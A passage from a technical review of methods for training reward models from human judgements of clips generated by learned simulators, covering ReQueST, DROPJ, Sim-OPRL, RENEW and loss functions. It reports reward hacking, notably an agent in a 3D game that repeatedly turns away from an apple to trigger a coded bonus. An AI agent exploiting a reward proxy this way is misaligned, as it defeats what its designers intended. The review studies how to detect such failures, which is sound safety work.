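| Cosmos3 | 333 | 0.298 |
| Cosmos3 with AFFECT | 257 | 0.694 |
| DreamDojo | 183 | 0.325 |
| DreamDojo with AFFECT | 188 | 0.490 |

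DreamDojo has the best video quality but predicts success less well than Ctrl-World, which has the worst video quality. AFFECT made DreamDojo's videos very slightly worse and its predictions of success considerably better. On a one-armed robot, AFFECT improved both, and DreamDojo's correlation rose from 0.468 to 0.790. Each policy checkpoint was tested on only 12 episodes, so modest differences between correlations may be due to chance. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues broadened the training data of a simulator on ten tasks, its path error fell by 35%, while one standard measure of picture quality became slightly worse.

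AFFECT adds known random noise to the robot's commands while it records. Suppose each unit of extra push moves an object further by an amount β. The method estimates β from the recordings and the matching value, β̂, from the simulator's own videos, then adds a penalty proportional to (β − β̂)². If the extra push has no effect in the simulator, β̂ is zero. If it moves the object in the wrong direction, β̂ has the wrong sign, even though the videos may look just as realistic and contain the same range of movements. Because the method compares averages over many recordings, the robot never has to repeat an attempt from exactly the same starting position.

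A simulator that pays too little attention to commands tends to err towards success, because its training data consist mostly of successes. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the prediction as a product of two factors:

p(video | first frame, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | first frame) × p_residual(video | first frame, actions).

The first factor represents what usually happens in such a scene, and the second represents the influence of the particular actions. If robots in the recordings nearly always pick up the cup, the first factor can outweigh a command to let go of it. The formula is a hypothesis about how the networks behave and does not describe their components, but it would explain why the simulators of Xu and colleagues showed success where the real attempts failed.

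Yang and colleagues call this tendency *optimism bias* and define it as the probability that the simulator shows the task succeeding when the actions would really make it fail. To measure it, they take successful actions and introduce one of six faults, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. Their benchmark covers 12 versions of current simulators and video generators. Automated evaluators score the videos, and the researchers checked these evaluators against more than 16,000 human judgements. Optimism bias was widespread, and neither better visual quality nor a larger network reliably meant that a simulator followed commands better. Wrongly showing success is worse for safety than wrongly showing failure, because a person cannot object to an accident that the simulator leaves out.

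Comparing success rates is a more direct test than comparing pictures. Across six combinations of task and policy, the success rates in WoVR+'s simulator had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the real robot. But the correlation can be high even if the simulator overestimates every success rate, as long as it ranks the policies correctly. A high correlation is also weak evidence that the simulator predicts the right outcome for a particular attempt. And the comparison took 120 real attempts for each combination, 720 in all. That is acceptable for pressing buttons and stacking cups, but not for tasks where a failed attempt is the accident the procedure is supposed to prevent.

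How good a simulator has to be depends on how long it must run without a new picture from the real environment. In the 3D game, contractors judged clips of 50 steps and the planner looked 100 steps ahead, both less than the 150 steps used in training. A full episode lasts up to 900 steps. Rahtz and colleagues would have liked to test the finished agent in the simulator before letting it act in the real game. That would require predictions that stay coherent for a whole episode and closely match the game. Their simulators were not good enough for this, so they tested the simulator and the reward model separately and gave the complete agent its first full trial in the real game.

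## Choosing which imagined trajectories people judge

In the 3D game, a contractor needed about 90 seconds to judge a clip lasting less than one second. The simulator can generate any number of clips, but people have time to judge only some of them, so it matters which ones they see.

The easiest way to make a clip is to start from a recorded frame and give the simulator random commands. Rahtz and colleagues made their first 500 clips this way, and the agent ate an apple in only about ten of them. At that rate, getting 100 such clips would mean showing people 5,000, which would take 125 hours at 90 seconds each. This matters less when contractors draw reward curves, because they can raise the score as the agent comes closer to an apple and so teach the reward model something even if the agent never gets there. But when the researchers used only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the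 first round gave the reward model only about ten examples of the agent doing the task. The resulting agent ate barely one apple per episode.

### How ReQueST searches for clips

Ideally, people would judge the clips whose labels improve the agent most. To calculate this *value of information*, a program would have to take each clip and each possible answer, update the reward model, find the best policy for it, and measure how well that policy does where the agent will finally act. This is far too much computation, so ReQueST uses simpler scores. It searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

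J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J estimates how informative the trajectory will be, and p(τ) is the probability that the learned simulator assigns to it, p(s₀) · Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). λ sets the balance between informative and realistic trajectories. The search starts with a trajectory and repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases the total. When the states are images, the search changes their latent states instead of the pixels, which also keeps the images more realistic.

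The search can change the states as well as the actions, so it can put the robot somewhere that its last command would not have taken it. Only the second term discourages this, and it has no effect when λ = 0. At the other extreme, written as λ = ∞, the search chooses only the actions and sometimes the starting state, and the simulator predicts all the later states. Every clip is then *feasible*, meaning that the simulator predicts it could happen.

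J depends on the current reward model, which in ReQueST consists of four networks. Each network i estimates the probability pᵢ(c) that the user would give a step the label c (good, neutral or unsafe), and p̄(c) is the average of the four. Each label has a fixed value, for example 10, 0 and −1 in Car Racing, and the predicted reward r̂ is the average of these values weighted by p̄. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* uses four versions of J:

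- *Disagreement.* J_u is the average over the steps of the clip of ¼ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)) measures how far two distributions are apart. If two networks put the probability of "unsafe" at 0.9 and the other two at 0.1, with "neutral" making up the rest, the score is 0.37. If all four put it at 0.5, the score is zero. J_u therefore finds steps where the labels so far fit several different reward models.
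- *Highest predicted reward.* J₊ = Σ r̂(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state after the action. This shows the user the behaviour that the reward model rates best. If the user calls it neutral or unsafe, they have found a case of reward hacking before the agent could act on it.
- *Lowest predicted reward.* J₋ = −J₊. Unsafe states are rare in ordinary behaviour, so the reward model would otherwise see few examples. These clips supply more, and they also reveal harmless states that the model wrongly rates as unsafe.
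- *Novelty.* Jₙ is the average distance between the clip and the clips that already have labels. The distance between two clips is the average of −exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖) over all pairs of a state s from one and a state s′ from the other, where f gives the latent state. This finds situations that nobody has judged, whatever their predicted reward.

One of these scores can reveal errors that the others miss. The four networks train on the same labels and differ only in their random seeds, so they could easily all mistake a hole in the floor for ordinary ground. J_u would not favour trajectories into the hole because the networks agree about it, and J₊ and J₋ would not because its predicted reward is neither high nor low. Only Jₙ might favour such trajectories.

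In Car Racing, the user first labels a few mediocre demonstrations, and the four networks train on them. ReQueST then runs four searches, one for each J, and each produces a 50-step clip. The user labels every step, about 200 in all. The networks retrain on all the labels collected so far, and the next four searches use the updated reward model. The clips also let the user inspect the reward model. The user can stop when clips with high predicted reward show good behaviour, clips with low predicted reward show bad behaviour, and clips the networks disagree about are also hard for a person to judge.

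The table shows what the searches found in two of the test tasks.

| Version of J | 2D navigation | Car Racing, feasible clips |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Positions on the boundaries of the goal and the trap | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | First the far corner of the map, later the goal | The car drives along the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | The trap | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
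| Novelty | The corners of the map | The car stands still |

The car stands still in the novelty clips because it was moving in most of the earlier ones. Such clips are new to the reward model but not very informative.

### Three tests with simulated users

The labels in these experiments came from programs that had access to the right answers. The researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds and compared ReQueST with two baselines, one that acted to maximise reward under the current reward model and one that acted at random. Both baselines could show the user only what happened in the training environment.

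The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It involves no sequence of actions, so it tests only the choice of queries. The training environment contained the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than the baselines, but its image generator had trained on all ten digits, so it could produce pictures of 0 to 4 for labelling, whereas the baselines had none.

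In the 2D navigation task, the agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started at (0, 0) in training and at (1, 1) in the test, close to a trap on the way to the goal. After training with ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe state in a set of test trajectories, and the agent never entered the trap. The baselines detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

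The navigation task also tested for reward hacking. The first demonstrations showed neutral states near the start and good ones further up and to the right, at the goal. The reward model extrapolated that states beyond the goal in the same direction would be even better. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral, and later queries moved to the goal. By the end, the reward model rarely labelled a neutral or unsafe state as good. The baselines never showed the user that corner, so their reward models still overrated it.

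In Car Racing, the training and test conditions were the same, and ReQueST still earned more reward than both baselines. The baselines' clips were too similar to each other and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

The researchers also left out each version of J in turn, and found that no version was the most useful in every task. In MNIST, where they used only disagreement and novelty, leaving out disagreement hurt performance. Novelty helped at first but later wasted labels, because the search kept producing grainy versions of the same few digits. In navigation, only leaving out disagreement made a difference. In Car Racing, leaving out the clips with low predicted reward hurt performance most, because those clips supplied the examples of the car leaving the road.

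### What the navigation result depends on

The researchers designed the navigation task so that ReQueST would succeed and the baselines, which rarely got near the trap, would fail, so the result is weaker evidence for safety than it sounds. When they tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse in both navigation and MNIST. Its advantage came from having people judge places the agent had not been, which is still useful for safety.

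The queries were also physically impossible. Each one consisted of a single step from the starting position to a new position. Under the hand-written dynamics, with noise of variance σ², the realism term for one step is

log p(τ) = −‖s₁ − s₀ − a₀‖² / 2σ² + constant.

The researchers set λ = 0, which let a query jump from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in one step without a penalty. Any λ above zero would have penalised such a jump heavily, because the agent could move at most 0.01 per step and would need at least 141 steps to make the same trip.

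They also tried feasible queries, which failed, as they had expected. Under the same speed limit, a feasible query of one step can show only positions very close to the start, so this failure is weak evidence about feasible queries in general. Longer clips, or clips that start from recorded positions nearer the trap, might have worked.

A user's answer can still be right when a trajectory contains an impossible jump. A position inside the trap is unsafe however the agent got there, and a person could see this on a map as easily as the program could. Impossible trajectories are a bigger problem when the states are pictures. In Car Racing, searches that could change the states freely produced clips that people could not have understood, even with a high λ. With λ = 0, one novelty search led to the white void beyond the edge of the map. The researchers therefore started each clip from a real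 recorded state and used the simulator to generate the rest, and these feasible clips gave the best results.

Another comparison separates the benefit of imagining trajectories from the benefit of searching for the best ones to label. The baseline also used the simulator, but took clips from it at random. In navigation, it drew random positions from anywhere on the map, and ReQueST's only advantage was learning faster. So being able to ask about any position probably explains most of the difference between no crashes and a 75% failure rate, and the four searches mainly saved labels. In Car Racing, ReQueST clearly did better than random commands in the simulator.

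Car Racing is therefore the better evidence for the method, because it combined a learned simulator, pictures and feasible clips. It is also an easy case for feasible clips, since the grass is always close enough to reach within 50 steps. But the researchers measured crashes and the recognition of unsafe states only in navigation. For Car Racing they reported the reward, which combines progress with a penalty for leaving the road.

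### Two rounds of search in the 3D game

Rahtz and colleagues simplified the search by keeping only the highest and lowest predicted reward, using only feasible clips, and running two rounds. Contractors first judged the 500 random clips, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting curves. They then used it to produce 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward. Judging the second set took two hours of one contractor's time, compared with eight for the first.

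Each search begins at a frame from the held-out recordings and changes only the commands. Let ôₜ be the picture the simulator predicts for step t. The effect of a small change in the command aₖ on the total predicted reward is

Σ (∂r̂/∂ôₜ) · (∂ôₜ/∂aₖ), summed over the steps t after k.

The first factor comes from the reward model and measures how a later picture changes the score. The second comes from the simulator and measures how the command changes that picture. The search adjusts all the commands at once in the direction that raises the total, or lowers it for the other 100 clips, and repeats this step many times.

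This works well when the score changes gradually. If the predicted reward rises steadily as an apple gets nearer, even a small turn towards the apple increases the total. If it rises only when the agent eats the apple, almost no small change affects the total, so the search has no direction to follow. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that this was a second reason the three labels worked badly, but they couldn't check because the reward models trained on those labels were too poor.

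They trained the final reward models on both sets of clips and did not test how much the second set contributed. They also noted that the situations reached through random commands or by seeking extreme predicted rewards might not resemble those the finished agent will meet. This was one reason a reward model's error on held-out judgements poorly predicted how well the agent would do.

To get a better test set, they briefly tried steering through the simulator themselves, for example by starting far from an apple and walking straight towards it. They gave this up because it would have taken too long for all six versions of the game.

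### Letting a person play in the simulator

DROPJ uses this kind of manual steering to produce all of its clips. In Car Racing, the user played ten episodes of about 30 seconds each in the learned simulator, deliberately driving on the grass as well as the road. The harder version took 60 episodes. A program then randomly selected short segments from these episodes. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried other ways of picking segments in early tests and found no significant advantage.

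To compare this with ReQueST, they built a variant called DROS. It uses the same three labels as ReQueST, so the main difference is that its clips come from human play. Real people gave the labels, unlike in the original ReQueST experiments. DROS had a higher average return for every number of labels they tried. When they compared the best model of each kind over ten trials, the difference in return was only weakly significant (p = 0.0605), and there was no difference in how often the car was on the grass. This comparison is therefore modest evidence that using human play produces a better agent, and no evidence that it produces a safer one.

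The difference in computing time is much larger. ReQueST needed 3 minutes and 14 seconds to produce one clip of 50 steps. The ReQueST model with the highest return used 45 clips, which took about 145 minutes to compute. The model with the best combination of return and safety used 75, which took about 242 minutes. Labelling took about another 102 minutes for the best ReQueST model and 61 for the best DROS model.

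Kazantzidis and colleagues count computing time as time the user spends waiting. That is true if the user sits through every round, but a computer could also prepare a large set of clips overnight. With only two rounds, as in the 3D game, the user would have to come back just once. Preparing clips overnight wouldn't reduce the computation, which grows with the length of the clips and the number of search steps. Human play avoids that computation but requires someone who can control the agent. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest hand tracking for robot arms and, for large vehicles, the remote-driving equipment that companies already use in tests.

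They also measured how varied the clips were. They moved a short window along each clip, turned the states in it into vectors of length 1, and computed the determinant of the matrix of the vectors' inner products. For two vectors at an angle φ, this is 1 − cos²φ, which is zero if the states are identical and one if they are completely different. They added up the determinants over each clip and averaged the totals over all clips, which gave a score of 25.64 for human play and 14.38 for ReQueST.

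This score measures the variety within each clip, so a hundred copies of one eventful clip would score as well as a hundred different ones. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore also mapped all the states in the clips, placing similar states close together. The states from human play spread across the map, while those from ReQueST formed tighter clusters, some of them in areas where human play had produced nothing. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent does not need to prioritise. This is reasonable for driving style but risky for safety, because accidents may happen in rare situations.

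DROPJ also has the user play before the reward model is trained, so the user can't target the model's mistakes, and no later step shows them what the finished model rates too highly. ReQueST's high-reward search was designed to do that. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using human play to train a sound first model and then one or a few rounds of search to find what the player missed. They didn't test the combination, but it would address the main weakness of each method and take a moderate amount of computing time.

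### Asking only about behaviour that might be best

ReQueST's four scores are rules of thumb. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a theory for nearly the same problem. They assume a fixed set of recordings without rewards and a person who can say which of two trajectories is better, and they try to find the best policy with as few answers as possible. They assume the person chooses τ₁ over τ₂ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁))), where R is the true return, so the answers are more reliable when the two returns are further apart.

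An earlier method, from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), shows people pairs of recorded trajectories. Pace and colleagues generate the pairs in a learned simulator instead. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, chooses each pair in three steps.

1. It takes every reward function that is still compatible with the answers so far and finds the best policy for each in the simulator. In practice, this means one policy for each of several reward networks. Where several learned simulators disagree about what happens next, it subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the policies avoid places that the recordings cover badly.
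2. It looks for the two policies whose trajectories divide the reward functions most, so that some of them strongly favour the first trajectory and others the second.
3. It runs both policies in the simulator and shows the person the results.

The algorithm keeps every policy that might still be the best as a candidate, which makes it optimistic about rewards. It is pessimistic about the simulator because judging a clip that could never happen wastes people's effort.

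The theory limits how much worse the final policy can be than the best possible one. If N is the number of answers and K collects the constants, the limits are roughly

recorded trajectories: ε_T + K · C / √N

simulated trajectories: ε_T + K / √N.

The first term, ε_T, is the loss from simulator errors. C measures how badly the recorded trajectories cover the comparisons that matter for finding the best policy, and it can be very large. In the simulator, the algorithm can generate those comparisons itself, so C drops out.

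The formulas also relate the number of answers people must give to the quality of the simulator. To get within ε of the best policy, the number of answers has to grow in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε_T is the gap caused by simulator errors alone. If the target is a gap of 20 points and simulator errors account for 15 of them instead of 10, people have to answer four times as many questions. If simulator errors account for 20 or more, the theory doesn't guarantee success with any number of answers.

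Pace and colleagues counted the answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second column of numbers is for Sim-OPRL. The last column is for a method that takes its trajectories from the real environment, which in these tests is also a program. That method has an advantage because it can keep improving its knowledge of the dynamics, but it lacks the safety of working offline.

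| Environment | Recorded pairs with the most uncertain answer | Simulated pairs | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP, a very small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treatment of sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Learning from simulated pairs took fewer answers than learning from recorded ones in every row. The reduction was about a quarter to a third in the three middle rows and much larger in the other two. In the small test problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism about the simulator. With fewer recordings, the algorithm needed more answers, as the theory predicts.

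The theory assumes that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one, that the uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the algorithm finds the best policy for each candidate. It also concerns return and does not limit the number of accidents.

These results need not conflict with the Car Racing experiment, in which the deliberately bad clips were the most useful. Sim-OPRL finds hazards that look attractive, even though it never looks for bad behaviour. If one candidate reward function allows driving on grass, the best policy for that function may cut a corner across the grass, and the person can then reject this. Nothing in the algorithm leads it to ask about a hazard that no candidate policy goes near, which is efficient if the agent always follows its policy exactly. But if a gust of wind or an error in the simulator pushes the agent off course, it may reach a place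 that nobody has judged. ReQueST's low-reward search offers some protection against this.

### Better measures and designed scenes

Much of the later work chooses queries by *information gain*, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward model. ReQueST's disagreement score is a simple version of this. The average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) over the four networks equals the uncertainty of their average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. For a single step, this is the information that the label gives about which of the four networks is right. But four networks are a very small sample of the reward models that might fit the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes information gain practical to compute for large networks by introducing a way to sample from a probability distribution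 over them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes the reward as a weighted sum of features and directs queries towards pairs of trajectories that differ in the features whose weights are still uncertain.

More information about the reward is not always useful. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, it does not matter which is right. In experiments by Pace and colleagues, asking about policies that might be the best worked better than reducing uncertainty about the reward in general.

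If a street has only one sensible route, a delivery robot can't learn there whether its user cares more about time or safety. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) therefore varies the scene as well as the trajectory. Its method, CRED, draws several possible reward functions from its current estimate and works out how the robot would behave if each were the true one. It then looks for scenes in which these behaviours differ in informative ways, and people rank the behaviours. In tests on grids and real street maps, this improved the learned rewards, which also carried over to other environments. A later paper, *CRED* (2026), describes each scene by parameters that determine its dynamics, so the search can cover scenes as well as trajectories.

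This is a more orderly way to do what λ = 0 did in the navigation task. The agent starts in a scene where the hazard is within reach, rather than jumping across the map in one impossible step. A learned simulator can reliably show only scenes similar to its recordings, whereas a program can redraw a grid or a street map at will.

### Clips in which the simulator is wrong

A search for high predicted reward can also find errors in the simulator. The term λ log p(τ) doesn't prevent this, because p is the simulator's own estimate of what is likely. If the simulator predicts that an agent can pass through a wall, a clip of the agent doing so counts as realistic.

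Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, point out that human judgements can make this worse. In their example, one trajectory through a maze reaches the goal in seven steps, and another takes three by cutting through a wall. A person asked which does the task better may choose the shorter one and so reward the simulator's error. In DROPJ, the user can skip clips in which the simulator is obviously wrong, which protects the reward model but doesn't correct the simulator.

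RENEW uses such clips to repair the simulator. People say which of two clips is more realistic, and training raises the probability the simulator assigns to their choice. RENEW starts its clips mostly from states where several versions of the simulator disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, the simulator at first predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, it predicted 93.2% correctly when the clips started from random states and 97.2% when RENEW chose the starting states. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, comparisons of clips from random starting states made the simulator worse, while RENEW improved it.

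A program that knew the true dynamics gave all these answers by checking which clip was closer to the truth. People can see that an agent has gone through a wall, but they would often miss a robot stopping a few centimetres too late. Comparisons also teach dynamics slowly. Without a trained simulator to start from, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to match a network trained on 1,000 recorded steps. But when nobody can safely record a hazard, a person's sense of what is physically possible may be the only way to correct the simulator.

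Sim-OPRL avoids trajectories where the simulator is uncertain, to get valid judgements of behaviour, while RENEW looks for them to find the simulator's mistakes. Improving both networks would require showing people both kinds of clip and asking a different question about each.

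## Training the reward model from human or automated judgements

The reward model learns from people's judgements of clips to predict rewards for situations that nobody has judged. A judgement can be a label for each step, a curve drawn along the clip, a choice between two clips, or a single verdict on whether the robot did its task. Each form needs its own *loss*, the quantity that training reduces.

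### Three labels

To predict the user's three labels (good, neutral or unsafe), each of ReQueST's four networks trains to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(c | s, a, s′),

where c is the label for the step from state s to state s′ under action a. A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives it 0.1.

Labels are quick to give, taking 1.66 seconds each on average in the Car Racing experiments of Kazantzidis and colleagues. But a label does not indicate how good or how unsafe a step is, so that has to come from the fixed value assigned to each label. In Car Racing, good is worth 10 and unsafe −1, to keep the car from driving too cautiously. In the navigation task of *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, good is worth 1 and unsafe −10, to keep the agent out of the trap.

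When the network is unsure, how much risk the agent takes depends heavily on these values, which no user has judged. Suppose the network divides its probability for a step between "good" and "unsafe". With the Car Racing values, the predicted reward is positive if the probability of "good" exceeds 1/11, whereas with the navigation values it must exceed 10/11.

### Curves drawn by hand

In the 3D game, Rahtz and colleagues asked for *reward sketches*. A contractor moves the mouse along the clip and draws a curve whose height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment, from −1 to 1. The reward model looks at one predicted picture ô at a time and trains to reduce the squared error

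loss = Σ (r − r̂(ô))²,

where r is the height of the curve at that picture.

Under the instructions, a view without apples scores 0, a distant apple scores a quarter of the maximum, a close apple scores half, and an apple right in front of the agent scores the maximum. Coming too close to the edge or a red block scores −1, even if there is an apple beside the agent. Contractors were told not to draw anything between 0 and −1. The curves therefore give gradual guidance towards apples but no gradual warning of danger, and the score drops wherever each contractor considers the agent too close.

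The 700 sketches took 10 hours and produced about 25,000 reward values. That is under a minute per sketch, although Rahtz and colleagues give 90 seconds as typical. Training the reward model then took about an hour on one GPU. Because most pictures show nothing of interest, 40% of each training batch came from moments close to an apple, 30% from moments close to a hazard, and 30% from the rest.

To find bad sketches, the researchers trained a small reward model, sorted the sketches by their loss, corrected the worst ones and trained the model again. This works well for careless drawing but needs some care with safety, because a correct sketch of a rare hazard can also have a high loss.

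An agent trained from sketches ate two of the three apples on average, about twice as many as the agent trained from labels or one moving at random. The shortage of clips with an eaten apple explains much of the difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using sketches instead of labels, because the version with sketches also had a bonus written in code.

The agent's performance, measured in apples eaten, stopped improving at roughly 250 sketches, a little over a third of the total. This measure doesn't count falls, so it doesn't show that 250 sketches are enough for safety. The plateau may also have little to do with the number of sketches. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of the reward model's mistakes came from the simulator's poor images, and more sketches would not have helped with those mistakes.

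They had no good way to tell in advance which reward model would work best. The most informative check was to steer through the simulator while watching a graph of the predicted reward, but this was too slow for comparing many models. In the end, they chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in the real game. They point out that this is not an option for a real task, because it would mean trying out agents with unverified reward models.

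### A bonus for looking away

The sketches measure closeness to an apple, so the agent could get the highest score by walking up to one and standing there. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues added a rule in code that gave the agent a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. They intended the rule to detect eating, since an apple disappears when the agent eats it.

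The agent sometimes earned the bonus in another way. It went up to an apple, turned sharply so that the apple left the picture, then looked back and did it again.

This gave a higher total discounted reward than standing beside an apple. The planner looks 100 steps ahead, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. Standing beside an apple for the whole plan, at the maximum reward of 1 per step, is therefore worth about 63. A single bonus at any point in the first 45 steps is worth more.

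The reward model was correct under the contractors' rules, which score a view without apples as 0 whether the agent has eaten the apple or turned away from it. A network that is given one image at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. The search for clips with high predicted reward could not have revealed the problem because it left out the bonus, so contractors had no chance to object to clips that exploited the bonus.

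In principle, the rule would also give the bonus to an agent that went from an apple to the edge within 15 steps, because a score of −1 is below 0.1. Rahtz and colleagues describe the turning trick but not this worse consequence.

They concluded that researchers should ask at the start whether the reward model needs a memory, because some events, such as eating an apple, can't be seen in a single picture. They also found curves awkward for tasks with several stages. Either each stage has its own curve, which requires a rule for moving from one to the next, or one curve covers every stage, and the person drawing it has to remember what the agent has already done.

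### Choosing between two clips

Contractors found it hard to draw the same height for the same distance in every video. A comparison avoids this, because the user only has to say which of two clips is better. Let d be the predicted return of clip A minus that of clip B. The probability that the user prefers A then follows the formula that Pace and colleagues also assume, known as the *Bradley-Terry model*:

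p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The user's answer becomes a number μ, normally 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for a tie. The reward model trains to reduce

loss = −Σ [μ log p + (1 − μ) log(1 − p)].

The user judges whole clips, so the network has to learn from many comparisons which moments mattered. These comparisons also do not determine the absolute level of the rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step would not change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length. This does not affect a planner that compares plans of equal length, but it means that a negative predicted reward is not a sign of danger and cannot be used as an alarm without further calibration.

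Kazantzidis and colleagues compared several kinds of answer in Car Racing, with real people judging the clips. The table shows how much feedback the best model for each kind needed. In all but the first row, the clips came from a person playing in the learned simulator.

| Method | Answer | Seconds per answer | Answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | One of three labels per step | 1.66 | 3,675 | 102 |
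| DROS | One of three labels per step | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
| DROP | Choice between two clips | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
| DROPe | Choice, with ties allowed | 7.36 | 500 | 62 |
| DROPJ | Choice with a safety reason | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |

After about 20 minutes of feedback, all three methods that use choices had a considerably higher return than DROS for the same amount of the user's time. But choices without a reason did not obviously reduce the time the car spent on the grass.

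### Adding a safety reason

A plain choice gives the same label to "B drove onto the grass" and "B was a bit slower". DROPJ separates the two by asking up to three questions: whether the first clip is safe, whether the second is safe, and, only if both are, which one the user prefers. In the main experiments, the answers become these labels:

| First clip | Second clip | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
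| Unsafe | Safe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.5 |
| Safe, preferred | Safe | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe, preferred | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe, equally good | 0.5 |

The loss function stays the same with the new labels. Suppose that clip A is better than clip B but the untrained reward model gives both the same return, so d = 0 and p = 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to d is p − μ. Its size is 0.5 if B goes onto the grass (μ = 1) and 0.25 if B is only slower (μ = 0.75), so at d = 0 the safety answer pushes the two returns apart twice as hard as the speed answer.

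The two labels also differ in how far training pushes the returns apart. The network fits a label of 0.75 exactly when p = 0.75, at d = ln 3, or about 1.10. If the gap grows beyond that, training pulls the returns back together. With a label of 1, training keeps pushing the returns apart however large the gap, though more and more weakly. At d = 3, for example, p is 0.953 and the loss has a slope of only 0.047.

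Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. Their proof relies on the first of these two effects. When predictions are uncertain, safety answers have a larger gradient, so training pushes the network harder to fit them. The argument is correct about training, but it does not guarantee safe behaviour afterwards.

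The pressure from a safety answer fades as the network learns to predict it. Once the network predicts the answer with p = 0.9, the slope is 0.1, less than the 0.25 of an ordinary answer on which it is still undecided. The number of answers of each kind also matters. If the network is undecided on 100 safety answers and 400 ordinary ones, the sizes of the slopes add up to 50 for the safety answers and 100 for the ordinary ones.

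Another gap in the argument concerns pairs of unsafe clips, which the proof counts among the safety answers. These pairs are labelled 0.5, so training on them doesn't change a network that rates both clips equally. If the network began to rate one clip higher, training would pull the ratings back together, even if one car had touched the kerb for a moment and the other had driven far across the grass.

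Finally, the agent acts on sums of rewards, so progress can outweigh danger. Suppose training has given driving on the grass a penalty of 3. Suppose also that ordinary answers have ranked four clips as fast, medium, slow and barely moving, with a gap of 1.10 between each and the next. If nobody compared the fast clip with the barely moving one, their returns can differ by 3.30, which is more than the penalty. When every plan that stays on the road barely moves and a fast one crosses the grass, the planner picks the fast one. The theorem also doesn't cover hazards that the reward model fails to recognise or the simulator fails to show.

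### What the reasons achieved in Car Racing

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained models with 500 answers each, varying the label weights for safety reasons (set to 1 above) and ordinary preferences (set to 0.75 above). For each pair of weights, they report the mean return and the share of steps the car spent on the grass or kerb.

| Ordinary weight | Safety weight 0.6 | Safety weight 0.75 | Safety weight 0.9 | Safety weight 1 |
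|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 446; 47.5% | 1,082; 21.4% | 1,272; 13.1% | 1,986; 0.2% |
| 0.75 | −235; 50.9% | 1,014; 19.2% | 1,332; 11.7% | 2,097; 0.0% |
| 0.9 | −365; 56.7% | −173; 53.6% | 1,095; 21.7% | 2,034; 1.1% |
| 1 | −658; 76.5% | −689; 78.8% | 547; 19.2% | 2,423; 6.3% |

The bottom right cell is equivalent to DROPe, since with both weights at 1 the reason doesn't affect the label. Lowering the ordinary weight to 0.75 cut the time on the grass from about 63 steps per 1,000-step episode to practically none, but also reduced the return by 13%. The car in this version slowed down carefully for bends, while in the other versions it often didn't slow down and briefly left the road or spun. A reinforcement learning agent with access to the game's true rewards reached a return of about 2,800.

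The grid also suggests that the stronger push on safety answers, the first effect, isn't the main one. A safety weight of 0.9 with an ordinary weight of 0.6 clearly gives safety priority, but the car was on the grass 13.1% of the time, twice as much as when both weights were 1 and safety had no priority. Raising the safety weight from 0.9 to 1 helped greatly in every row. This increases the initial push only from 0.4 to 0.5, but it removes the limit on the gap, which is ln 9, or about 2.2, for a label of 0.9. Removing the limit is therefore a likelier explanation, although Kazantzidis and colleagues do not discuss it. Each cell seems to represent a single trained model, so small differences between cells mean little.

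The differences between DROPe and DROPJ were statistically significant, with p = 0.0058 for the return and p = 0.0215 for time on the grass. These tests compare ten drives by the best model of each kind. They show that the two models differ, but they don't measure how much the result would vary if other people gave the answers. When a second person answered all the DROPJ questions, the resulting model had a return of 2,086 and never touched the grass. This is useful confirmation, but the sample of people is very small.

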